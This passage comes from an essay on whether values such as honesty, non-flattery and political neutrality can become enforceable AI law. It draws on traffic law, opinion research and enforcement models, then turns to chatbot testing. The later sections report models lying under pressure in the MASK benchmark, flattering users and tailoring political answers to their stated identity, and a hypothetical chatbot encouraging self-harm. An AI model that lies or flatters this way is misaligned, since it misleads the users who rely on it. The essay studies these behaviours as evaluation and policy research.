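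He and Bozeman turned the idea into a list for assessing new technologies. It includes civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, public safety and public health, but doesn't name honesty or political neutrality. Some people could derive both from democratic governance, since voters need reliable information, but others could derive a chatbot developer's right to be partisan from civil liberties. Nelson accepts that people disagree in this way, but he expects experience and debate to show where they agree.

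His examples help show when a public value can become an enforceable rule. Shared dismay at snake-oil medicines helped produce the US Food and Drug Administration, but regulators needed rules they could check against ingredients, labels and trial results. In 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans sharing explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Judges can decide whether somebody published such an image without a theory of privacy. It is harder to recognize when flattery is "excessive". Public values can therefore justify a legislature in taking up a problem, but someone still has to define conduct that a developer can identify and avoid, and people who share the value may disagree about what that conduct is.

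### Germany's rule on unavoidable collisions

In July 2021, Germany wrote a specific value into law that conflicts with what many people say they want. An amendment to its Road Traffic Act allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas, and Section 1e requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that gives top priority to protecting human life. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives differently because of personal characteristics.

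If a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can only steer toward an eight-year-old or an eighty-year-old, a developer may program it to slow down as much as possible, but not to spare the child over the older person. The rule follows a 2017 recommendation by a government-appointed ethics commission that age, sex, and physical or mental condition must not count in such decisions.

For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues showed visitors to a website a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and asked which to spare. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were about as strong. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger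 in a group that included much of Latin America.

The German legislature departed from this preference, but the survey is weak evidence that the statute was a mistake. The respondents were volunteers, and most of those who gave personal details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The survey also made them choose between two outcomes, so nobody could ask the car to ignore age. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most people preferred equal treatment. The apparent conflict between the statute and the public may have come largely from how the question was asked.

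Even if the preference for saving the young were real and widespread, legislators would have reason to be cautious about writing it into law. Moral Machine respondents also tended to save people of high social status over people of low status, and few legislators would put that in a traffic code. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violated the passengers' dignity. Ranking lives by age would invite a similar challenge. Older people, if they were a minority, could also fairly object that the majority had voted to reduce their protection.

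Age differs from status because nearly everyone has been young, so a rule favoring the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. A child also has more years to lose. If a representative survey offered equal treatment as an option and most people, including most of the elderly, still chose to save the child, German legislators would owe them a fuller explanation of the law, but wouldn't be obliged to change it. Awad and colleagues thought anyone writing rules for machines should at least know the public's preferences, though they didn't want officials simply to copy them.

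Though the evidence of public support for it is mixed, the German rule is also easier to apply than California's flattery clause. An inspector can in principle check whether a vehicle's software uses a person's age to choose a path.

### When majorities contradict each other

A legislature might not learn what the majority wants even from perfect surveys. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit studied it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose a user tells a chatbot that crime has doubled in her city. Three groups of equal size each consider whether the claim is false, whether AI should correct false claims, and whether the chatbot should correct this one.

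| | Is the claim false? | Should AI correct false claims? | Should AI correct this claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority's views on what AI should do can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose the public splits into three equal groups over whether a chatbot should correct the claim that crime has doubled. Group A thinks the claim is false and wants AI to correct false claims, so it supports the correction. Group B also thinks the claim is false but opposes correcting it, because it thinks chatbots shouldn't lecture people. Group C wants AI to correct false claims but believes that crime really has doubled, so it opposes the correction too. As a result, two-thirds of the public think the claim is false, two-thirds want AI to correct false claims,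 and two-thirds oppose correcting this one.

List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always produce complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally and treats every question in the same way. A legislature can avoid inconsistency by letting some questions decide others, but the result can depend on which questions it votes on. In this case, the chatbot must correct the user if the legislature votes on the claim and the general principle and derives the answer from them, but must not correct the user if it votes only on this reply.

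The dilemma can arise without an even three-way split. Suppose 70% of people think a claim is false, 70% want AI to correct false claims, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only 49% hold both (0.7 × 0.7), so a narrow majority may oppose the correction. This can't happen if more than 75% accept each premise, because fewer than 25% then reject each one, so fewer than half reject at least one and a majority accepts both.

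A pollster who asks people about principles and a researcher who shows them particular AI answers could find opposite majorities in the same public without either making a mistake. Lawmakers usually vote on a general rule and leave officials to decide which claims are false. Both groups could follow majority opinion and still require a reply that most people oppose. Before claiming public support for a truthfulness mandate, lawmakers would need to ask people about the rule and show them the replies it would produce.

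## Whether laws change opinion or provoke resistance

A legislature might write a value into law before the public agrees on it and expect agreement to follow. Many drivers once resented seat-belt laws that few would now repeal. Others would rather persuade the public first, and expect a premature law to cause evasion and resentment. Research on marriage, abortion, alcohol and tax gives each side some support, and a law's effect seems to depend largely on who has to obey it and who has to help enforce it.

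### How a law might change minds

Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for a law's influence on beliefs and behavior apart from its penalties. In the simplest version, people learn from a law what others approve of. A smoker who hears that her city has banned smoking in restaurants may conclude that most of her neighbors dislike smoke, and put out her cigarette even where no inspector will come. She has changed her mind about what her neighbors think, though she may enjoy smoking as much as ever.

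People may also change their behavior first and their attitudes afterwards. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, while those paid $20 rated them at −0.05. The students paid $20 could explain their lie by the money, but $1 was too little to excuse it, so the others apparently persuaded themselves that the tasks hadn't been so bad. If legal penalties work the same way, a heavy fine may make people obey without changing their attitudes, because they can tell themselves they obey only to avoid it.

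Finally, a law can make a practice familiar. A restaurant owner who feared that a smoking ban would ruin her business could see a year later whether her customers had left. Learning what other people approve of could change beliefs within days, but familiarity takes months or years to develop, so surveys taken just before and just after a legal change may miss its effects.

### Evidence from rulings on marriage and abortion

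Between March and July 2015, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 Americans several times about their own attitudes to same-sex marriage and how much public support they thought it had. During that period, the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry nationwide. Participants gave higher estimates of public support just after the ruling, and the increase persisted weeks later, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Liberals and conservatives both raised their estimates, but their own attitudes did not change.

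Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with 1,673 people. Some read that experts expected the Court to favor same-sex marriage, and others read the opposite. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that those who expected a favorable ruling thought the public was more supportive and were more accepting themselves. The real ruling made people think the public was more supportive but did not make them more accepting. Tankard thinks this is because religion and other beliefs keep people's opinions from changing.

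Beliefs about other people's opinions still matter, because someone who thinks most people accept same-sex marriage may treat a gay colleague more politely, whatever she privately thinks. But on this evidence, a legislature that hoped to create agreement would mostly have made people think that others agree. Over several years, that belief might move private opinion in the same direction, which a five-month survey couldn't detect.

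A court ruling may also raise people's estimates of how many others disagree with it. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues studied the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion against majority opinion. They interviewed one group of Americans repeatedly and also interviewed fresh samples. After the ruling, people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the repeated group and 2.0 in the fresh samples. Their own views on legal abortion didn't change in the repeated group, but moved 2.6 points against the ruling in the fresh samples.

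Clark and colleagues think people were responding to coverage of protests and polls. That could explain *Obergefell* too, since Americans saw both the ruling and crowds celebrating it. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that the public reaction may influence these estimates more than the decision does. A legislature can't count on people taking an unpopular law as a sign that others approve of it.

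*Dobbs* also changed how people judged the Court. Among respondents surveyed more than once, Democrats' rating of its legitimacy fell by 11.3 points from the weeks before a draft leaked to the final ruling, while Republicans' rating rose by nearly 8. Other contentious rulings that June may have contributed, but much of the change came right after the leak, before those rulings.

### Whether people resist an imposed change

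*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) compares attitudes before and after states legalized same-sex marriage, using the fact that they did so at different times. It draws on about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. The tests measured both self-reported bias and bias inferred from how quickly people sort words and pictures.

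Antigay bias was already stable or falling before same-sex marriage became legal, then fell about twice as fast in states that had legalized it locally, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019). In the 15 states that hadn't, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court imposed the change in 2015. Eric Hehman, who led the research, suggested that support in those states was not yet high enough for a majority to accept the ruling.

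The contrast fits the idea that people accept a value more readily when their own community adopts it, but states that legalized early differed from the others in many ways. Hehman acknowledged that growing acceptance may have led to legalization as well as followed it. "Locally" is also a loose term, since courts made the change in many states, including Massachusetts, the first to legalize. Hehman later told Inverse that he suspected the increase in bias had since evened out.

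Other researchers looked for a backlash and didn't find one. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues combined online experiments with surveys taken around real events and found no surge of antigay opinion, even among evangelical Christians. For one survey, they questioned more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, weeks before the Supreme Court ruled twice in favor of gay rights, according to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay compared surveys from before and after marriage equality and likewise found no large or lasting negative reaction, according to the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016).

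These findings can be reconciled. Volunteers on a bias-testing website aren't a cross-section of the country, and a brief rise in bias in 15 states could disappear in a national survey. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), Bishin and colleagues also argue that political leaders often create what journalists call backlash by organizing existing opponents. A law can therefore face determined lawsuits and campaigns even if hardly anyone has changed their mind.

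The longer-term effect is uncertain because studies that cover more countries conflict. Using European surveys from 2002 to 2016, Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Do laws shape attitudes?* that attitudes toward sexual minorities improved after countries legally recognized same-sex couples, especially among more conservative groups. But *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, which uses a worldwide survey from 1989 to 2014, found an effect only on people who were already supportive. Legal recognition may persuade doubters in Europe but not elsewhere, or the surveys may differ too much to compare.

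### Hanging and Prohibition

Parliament suspended hanging for murder in Great Britain in 1965 for a five-year trial, and made the change permanent in 1969. Polls at the time found large majorities for keeping the death penalty. The British Social Attitudes survey first asked about it in 1986, when 74% still thought it the most appropriate sentence for some crimes. Members of Parliament rejected repeated attempts to bring it back in the decades before support first fell below half, to 48%, in 2014.

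The law came before public support and lasted, but it is hard to say how much of the change in opinion it caused. Over half a century, older voters died, and younger ones grew up without executions. French polls also suggest that opinion can change back. In September 1981, as France's parliament abolished the death penalty, 62% of people in a Sofres poll wanted to keep it. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 55% said they would restore it. Abolition has nevertheless survived, and legislators wrote it into the constitution in 2007.

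American Prohibition began with much broader formal agreement. In 1919 the states ratified a constitutional amendment against making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors", and 46 of the 48 eventually approved it. The amendment didn't define the phrase, so Congress defined it as any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol, which surprised supporters who had expected to keep beer and light wine. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% of that level within several years. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

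Prohibition reduced drinking but failed badly at creating agreement. Abolishing hanging was different because very few people had to obey the change. Judges stopped passing death sentences, and citizens who still believed in hanging had no way to carry it out. Prohibition also applied only to some people, since it banned supplying alcohol but not drinking it. But there were thousands of suppliers, and their customers had no reason to report them because they wanted the product.

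### Enforcement by people who obey

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson built a model around that last problem in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). They note that enforcement relies heavily on tips. In 2014 data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detections and law enforcement agencies for 2.2%.

Each person in the model prefers some level of a harmful behavior, such as hiding sales from the tax office. She also wants to match her business partner, because mismatched accounts are awkward for both. The law sets a maximum level. The government detects some breaches itself but otherwise depends on partners to report them. Law-abiding people report a law-breaking partner, since this brings the partner's behavior closer to their own. Law-breakers stay silent because an investigation would expose them too,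 so breaking the law becomes safer as more people do it.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows why the speed of a change can matter. Suppose 100 firms trade in random pairs. Twenty declare all their sales, and the other 80 hide 30% of theirs. A firm pays a $100 fine if its partner reports it. Reducing the hidden share by 10 percentage points in a year costs a firm $10, and the cost grows with the square of the change, so 20 points cost $40 and 30 points cost $90.

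- **Abrupt ban.** The government forbids all hiding at once. A firm that keeps hiding sales has about a one-in-five chance of meeting an honest partner, so it expects to pay about $20. Obeying costs $90. All 80 firms break the law, and they face the same choice the next year.
- **Gradual ban.** The government lowers the permitted share to 20%, then 10%, then zero, a year apart. Each step costs a firm $10, which is less than the expected fine of at least $20, so every firm obeys each time.

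The abrupt ban could have worked if the firms had expected one another to obey it. If nearly every partner were ready to report, the expected fine would be close to $100, more than the $90 cost of obeying. The same law can therefore produce almost complete obedience or widespread evasion, depending on what people expect. A fine above $450 would have forced the firms to obey from the start, because one-fifth of it is more than $90.

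Acemoglu and Jackson proved the contrast between abrupt and gradual laws only for cases in which people care a great deal about matching their partners and the government detects few breaches itself. There, a sudden strict law fails at first because even people who obeyed the old one don't report the new breaches, since forcing a partner down to the new limit would leave the two too far apart in behavior. With gradual tightening, each generation gets used to a slightly lower level and is willing to enforce the next one. They give the example of smoking bans, which governments first applied to public places such as restaurants and cinemas and later extended to offices.

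In the model, a modest increase in fines reduces the number of people who break the law, but those who still break it do so by a wider margin, because the mildest offenders have dropped out and the rest now match themselves to more extreme partners. The model also implies that an excessively strict law can weaken a different law. Someone who has broken a drug law, for example, will hesitate to call the police about a theft.

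The model fits Prohibition better than it fits some other sudden reforms. Acemoglu and Jackson themselves mention federal civil rights law, which quickly changed behavior in the American South despite strong local resistance. Federal officials and courts did much of the enforcing there, so the law depended less on white Southerners reporting their neighbors.

### Kahan's gentle nudges

Enforcement depends not only on people reporting breaches but also on police officers, prosecutors, judges and jurors being willing to apply the penalty. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), Dan Kahan, an American law professor, assumed that these people want to do their duty and enforce the law but don't want to condemn someone much more harshly than they think he deserves. When a legislature sets a severe penalty for conduct they consider a minor fault, their reluctance outweighs their sense of duty.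 Prosecutors drop cases and jurors acquit. Everyone else then sees the offense go unpunished and concludes that it can't be very serious, which strengthens the old norm.

Kahan called this the problem of sticky norms. His remedy was a penalty only slightly harsher than the typical juror would choose. A juror's sense of duty then outweighs her reluctance to convict. As convictions become normal, people come to regard the conduct as worse, and the legislature can raise the penalty again. He applied the argument to offenses such as drunk driving and domestic violence, which many officials once treated leniently.

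His argument implies that jurors who think hiding sales is a minor matter may refuse to impose the $450 fine in the illustration, and firms that expect this will ignore the law. Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment gives another reason to start with mild penalties, since people may be more likely to adopt a rule as their own if they obey it under a mild threat rather than a severe one.

With gentle penalties, though, victims go on suffering while the norm changes. A battered wife in the 1980s had good reason to object to a plan that would treat her husband's violence as a small offense for another ten years. Gradual tightening is easier to defend where the harm is modest or uncertain.

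### How much of this applies to AI

None of these studies concerned AI, and some of their results apply to it better than others. An AI mandate falls on companies rather than on millions of citizens, and a few large developers supply many of the models. A regulator can also put the same questions to every major chatbot, whereas a tax office cannot audit every shop. In these respects, a mandate resembles the abolition of hanging more than Prohibition. Developers can obey a rule that most of their users dislike, and the spiral of evasion in Acemoglu and Jackson's model is less likely to start.

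A rule against flattery also resembles Prohibition because many customers want what the law forbids and would have little reason to complain. Acemoglu and Jackson found that a law is harder to enforce when law-breakers deal mainly with each other, as smugglers do. A child who enjoys an AI's flattery isn't breaking the law, but she is as unlikely as a smuggler to report it. Users notice political slant more readily, so a regulator who relied on complaints would receive many about slant but few about flattery, and would need employees and auditors to report what users don't.

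The model's result that one strict law can weaken another could also apply here. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot on a developer's AI model and discovers that the AI sometimes encourages self-harm. If the company also suspects that its chatbot's praise is "excessive", it may not report the self-harm problem, because a report could bring in investigators. An amnesty for companies that report such problems would reduce that risk.

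Kahan's argument applies most directly to the penalties in Adam's Law. The maximum for negligence is $5,000 per affected child, so a chatbot that praised a million children too warmly could in theory cost its operator $5 billion. A judge who considers warm praise a minor fault might avoid that outcome by ruling that the praise wasn't excessive, and her ruling would protect other flattering chatbots. The law phases in its audits, but the flattery clause applies in full from the first day. Prosecutors could follow Kahan by first seeking modest penalties for conduct that almost nobody would defend, such as a chatbot praising a child's plan to stop eating. They wouldn't need this caution with the clause on encouraging self-harm, because it doesn't conflict with what people already believe.

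The flattery clause would probably affect public opinion more through changes to the product than through news of the law. News of *Obergefell* reached almost everyone, whereas the clause is one line in a long statute. A user who doesn't know that a law made her chatbot blunter can't take the change as a sign of what other people approve. She also hasn't changed her own behavior, so she has nothing to justify to herself. But she might get used to blunt answers, and the mandate could build public support that way.

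Users might also dislike the changes a law requires. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. No law had required the change. If one had, OpenAI could have blamed legislators, and users might have directed their complaints at them.

If an agency defines a politically neutral AI answer on abortion, Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of the agency might also move in opposite directions, as their opinions of the Supreme Court did after *Dobbs*. This could happen even if neither side changes its mind about what neutrality requires. Federal officials have already softened a purchasing clause on neutral AI, so a strict initial rule may not last long enough to change anyone's habits.

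A legal definition may have more influence where people haven't formed a view. The law in *Dobbs* banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Clark and colleagues found that before the decision, respondents' average estimate of when a fetus could survive outside the womb was above 15 weeks. Afterwards, it was below 15 weeks, although medicine hadn't changed. People had apparently taken the number in the case as a guide to a medical fact, even though their moral views didn't change. Few people have a settled idea of when a chatbot's praise becomes sycophantic, so a statutory definition might gradually become the ordinary one, whether or not it was a good one. California's legislators gave up most of that influence when they removed the definition from Adam's Law.

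## Whether honesty and neutrality can be tested

An inspector who enforces a value mandate has to compare a chatbot's answers with a different standard for each property she tests. If a used-car chatbot tells a buyer that a gearbox is sound, the inspector can check whether this is true by examining the gearbox. She can't check whether it is honest in the same way, because she would have to compare the answer with what the system itself represents as true, which she can't see. She can test for sycophancy only if she knows what the chatbot would have told a different customer, and for political slant in an answer about gun control only if she has some idea of what a neutral answer would be. Researchers have built tests for honesty, sycophancy and political slant, and some are much more reliable than others.

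### Comparing a model with itself

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test honesty without looking inside the model. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test works like this:

1. The testers give the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example while drafting a press statement.
2. They also ask about the fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
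3. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the point.
4. A second AI model reads every reply and extracts the version of the fact it contains. A program counts a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts the belief.

A model that answers 11.4% when asked neutrally and "below 5%" under pressure has lied, while one that answers 9% both times is wrong but honest. A regulator who tested only accuracy would have missed a problem in the models available in early 2025. Those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these scores are out of date.

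MASK has obvious gaps as a legal test of honesty. It leaves out disputed topics and lies of omission, so a chatbot selling cars could praise the seats, not mention a faulty gearbox, and pass. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. It also defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when not under pressure. A model trained to always repeat a profitable falsehood would therefore count as honest, as Evans and colleagues feared.

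Some of the examples also fit a consumer law poorly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, and one is a plain request to produce disinformation. A user who asks for a false leaflet isn't deceived when she gets one, though her readers may be. Another kind of pressure is more useful to an inspector. It gives the model private facts in its system prompt and encourages it to tell the user something else. If the dealer's prompt mentions the failing gearbox and the chatbot calls it sound, the inspector can skip the belief questions, because the chatbot's answer contradicts its written prompt.

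xAI has used MASK to decide whether a model is fit for release. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a dishonesty rate below 50%. Eight of the ten prominent models would have met that limit, but xAI's own Grok 2 would not have. The company listed the test under the risk of losing control of AI, and the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, the section on loss of control still covers deception and sycophancy but no longer names MASK or gives a numerical limit. A legislature that copied the 2025 limit would have adopted a standard that most models already met and that xAI soon removed from this section.

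Newer work tests whether a model tells users when its evidence is weak. *Polistemics* (2026) reports an experiment on election information that varied the evidence available to models, which was sometimes vague, contradictory or absent. When the evidence was vague or contradictory, models often answered confidently instead of pointing out the problem. Many of those answers were still correct, probably because the models had learned the parties' positions in training. A truthfulness test would have passed these answers, even though they gave users a false impression of how well the evidence supported them.

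### Changing the user and keeping the question

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), sycophancy means following the views that a user has stated or hinted at. An inspector can look for this without knowing the right answer by posing as two different people, asking the same question as each, and comparing the replies.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt also included a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view, that share fell to 14–43%, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat had a smaller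 effect, raising the share from 70–77% to 85–93%.

The result may be lopsided because the models were already answering as if the user were progressive, which would leave little room to move further left. When the researchers asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies only as evidence of behavior, since a model's account of itself may not match how it computes an answer.

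A model in this test could take "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, in which case it would be following an instruction. Multiple-choice questions also don't resemble ordinary use. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes LLM-BIAS-BENCH, a test that replaces the questionnaire with a longer conversation because real users argue back and press for a definite answer.

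None of this measures praise, which is what the California clause restricts. An inspector could submit the same short story twice, once as the work of the fourteen-year-old user and once as the work of a stranger. If the chatbot is far warmer in the first case, its praise depends on whose story it thinks it is reading. That difference may be appropriate, since a good teacher is also gentler with a pupil than with a published author, and a chatbot that called every story wonderful would show no difference. The comparison can reveal inconsistent praise, but somebody still has to judge how good the story is and how much encouragement a fourteen-year-old should get to decide whether the praise is excessive.

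### A newspaper's test of slant

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models for political slant with questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the method. The newspaper asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post then asked each model every question five times and had another AI model sort the replies. This model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

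| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, so even a developer that wants a particular slant may not get it. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

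OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the results, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. Anthropic's complaint is fair, since a 30-word limit makes a model more likely to drop one side of an argument. The Post also supplied its own system prompt through an interface meant for developers, so it wasn't testing quite the same product that customers see. Still, all six models had the same word limit, and Gemini fit in both sides.

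The 98% shows only that two readers applied the categories alike, not that the categories were right. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini gave an argument in favor. The scoring counts that as balance, though some people would call it the least acceptable answer of the six.

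Other ways of measuring slant give different results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how models voted on Swiss referendum proposals. Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than an ideology. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 mostly international disputes, including Kashmir and Tibet. The models kept the same stance under different prompts in 118 of 216 cases. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect, so a chatbot could pass an inspection in English and fail it in Spanish.

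Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an evaluation based on reference answers that illustrate the company's model specification. The evaluation checks for five kinds of bias, including language that dismisses the user's viewpoint. This kind of evaluation would suit a law that holds companies to their published specifications, but the company writes both the specification and the test.

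### Separating a preference from bad reasoning

A model might favor one side of a dispute because it weighs evidence unfairly, or because the evidence favors that side. David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, want to measure these separately. On their project page, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, they define two quantities. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how far a model favors certain views, people or institutions. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it tests claims, recalls facts, represents opposing arguments and makes forecasts. They combine the two into a measure of ideological bias:

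IB = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose two models have the same preference of 0.6. The one with an integrity score of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06, while the one with a score of 0.2 has a bias of 0.48. A model with perfect integrity has no bias under this formula, however strongly it favors one side.

That makes sense for a factual dispute such as whether the earth is flat, where a model shouldn't be neutral. It makes less sense for abortion, because accurate recall and good forecasts can't show which moral view is right, so a high integrity score shouldn't excuse a model that always takes one side. The formula also gives a bias of zero to a careless model with no overall preference. An inspector would need to sort questions into factual and moral ones before using the formula, and many political questions are both.

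Their turnabout tests are more promising. The testers show a model the same study or news article twice, changing only its political associations, and check whether the model judges both versions by the same standard. Rozado reports results from thirty models in an update on the page. When the material wasn't political, such as a mathematical proof or a CV, the models favored people on the left only slightly, and more capable models did so less. When the material itself was political, the leftward tilt was larger, and it was no smaller in more capable models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the tilt but didn't remove it.

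The researchers have submitted these results to a conference and still plan to give people the same tasks. Comparing the model with people matters for a legal standard because a model that judges political evidence unevenly might still be fairer than the official inspecting it. An inspector can use a turnabout test without deciding who is right about immigration, but she has to construct two equally good studies and check that the model treats them equally.

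### The missing "unaltered" model

In their July 2026 comment to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to measuring distortion at all. A model can only be distorted relative to some original, and they argue that there is no "unaltered" model that the agency could tell developers to return to. A model trained only to predict text has little practical use, and developers can't complete post-training without deciding which answers are better.

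Asking ordinary people to make those decisions doesn't produce a neutral model either. The groups quote Rozado and Tetlock, who expect even a representative panel of raters to pass on the norms and biases of its society and time. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think developers can only approximate neutrality. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate views are political positions too, so taking a middle position doesn't make a model neutral.

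This is a convincing argument against any rule that defines bias as departure from a model's natural state. It doesn't show that nobody can identify a lie. There is no neutral way to write a sales brochure, yet courts regularly decide whether a brochure made a false claim about a product. If a dealer's emails show that he knew about the gearbox and told his developer to make the chatbot deny it, a judge can find a deliberate lie without any theory of an unaltered chatbot. She can compare the answer with the gearbox and the emails, and she can establish intention from what the people involved wrote and did. (The negligent-falsehood standard of Evans and colleagues would spare her even that.)

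The groups agree that individual facts in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate, and that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries. But they argue that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a model's behavior as a whole, just as it has none for a search engine's ranking.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a developer trains a model to play down crime statistics. If the model gives the true figure when asked neutrally and a lower one in a conversation about race, an inspector can show the contradiction. If it always gives the true figure but adds two paragraphs on flaws in police records, the inspector cannot point to a false statement. She would have to argue that the added context is slanted, which is very hard to show without a neutral baseline.

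### What an audit would find

Even a clear definition and a fairly good detector can produce misleading numbers when violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dishonest answers 1% of the time. An auditor's detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. In a sample of 10,000 answers:

- 100 are dishonest, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector flags 495 of them.
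- The detector flags 585 answers in all, or 5.85%. Only 90 of those, about 15%, are real breaches.

A perfectly honest chatbot would have had 5% of its answers flagged. A statute that set the limit at 3% of flagged answers would fail every chatbot, and one that set it at 6% would pass both this chatbot and the perfectly honest one. Treating each flag as a violation would be worse, since about 85% of the accusations would be false.

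An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can calculate the true rate of dishonesty by subtracting the false-flag rate from the share of answers flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-flag rate: (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 1%. But if she believes the false-flag rate is 4% when it is really 5%, she will calculate a dishonesty rate of about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If she believes it is 6%, her estimate falls below zero. She also needs a large sample, because a perfectly honest chatbot could easily get anywhere from 37 to 63 flags in 1,000 answers by chance, and the chatbot that is dishonest 1% of the time would average about 59.

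Real detectors may well be less accurate than this one. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 MASK examples by hand, and their automated verdicts matched those labels 86.4% of the time. That is adequate for ranking models that lie in a third of cases under pressure, but if a model lied in only 1% of cases, the errors would outnumber the lies.

A legislature that wants a numerical limit should apply it to the corrected rate, with a margin for error, and specify the test conditions, because a 1% rate is much harder to achieve under pressure to lie than in ordinary conversations. It would be safer to use flags to choose which answers people read. A second detector with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would flag about 106 of the 585 flagged answers again, and 81 of those, or roughly 77%, would be real breaches. But detectors built on similar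 AI models will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Training to the test

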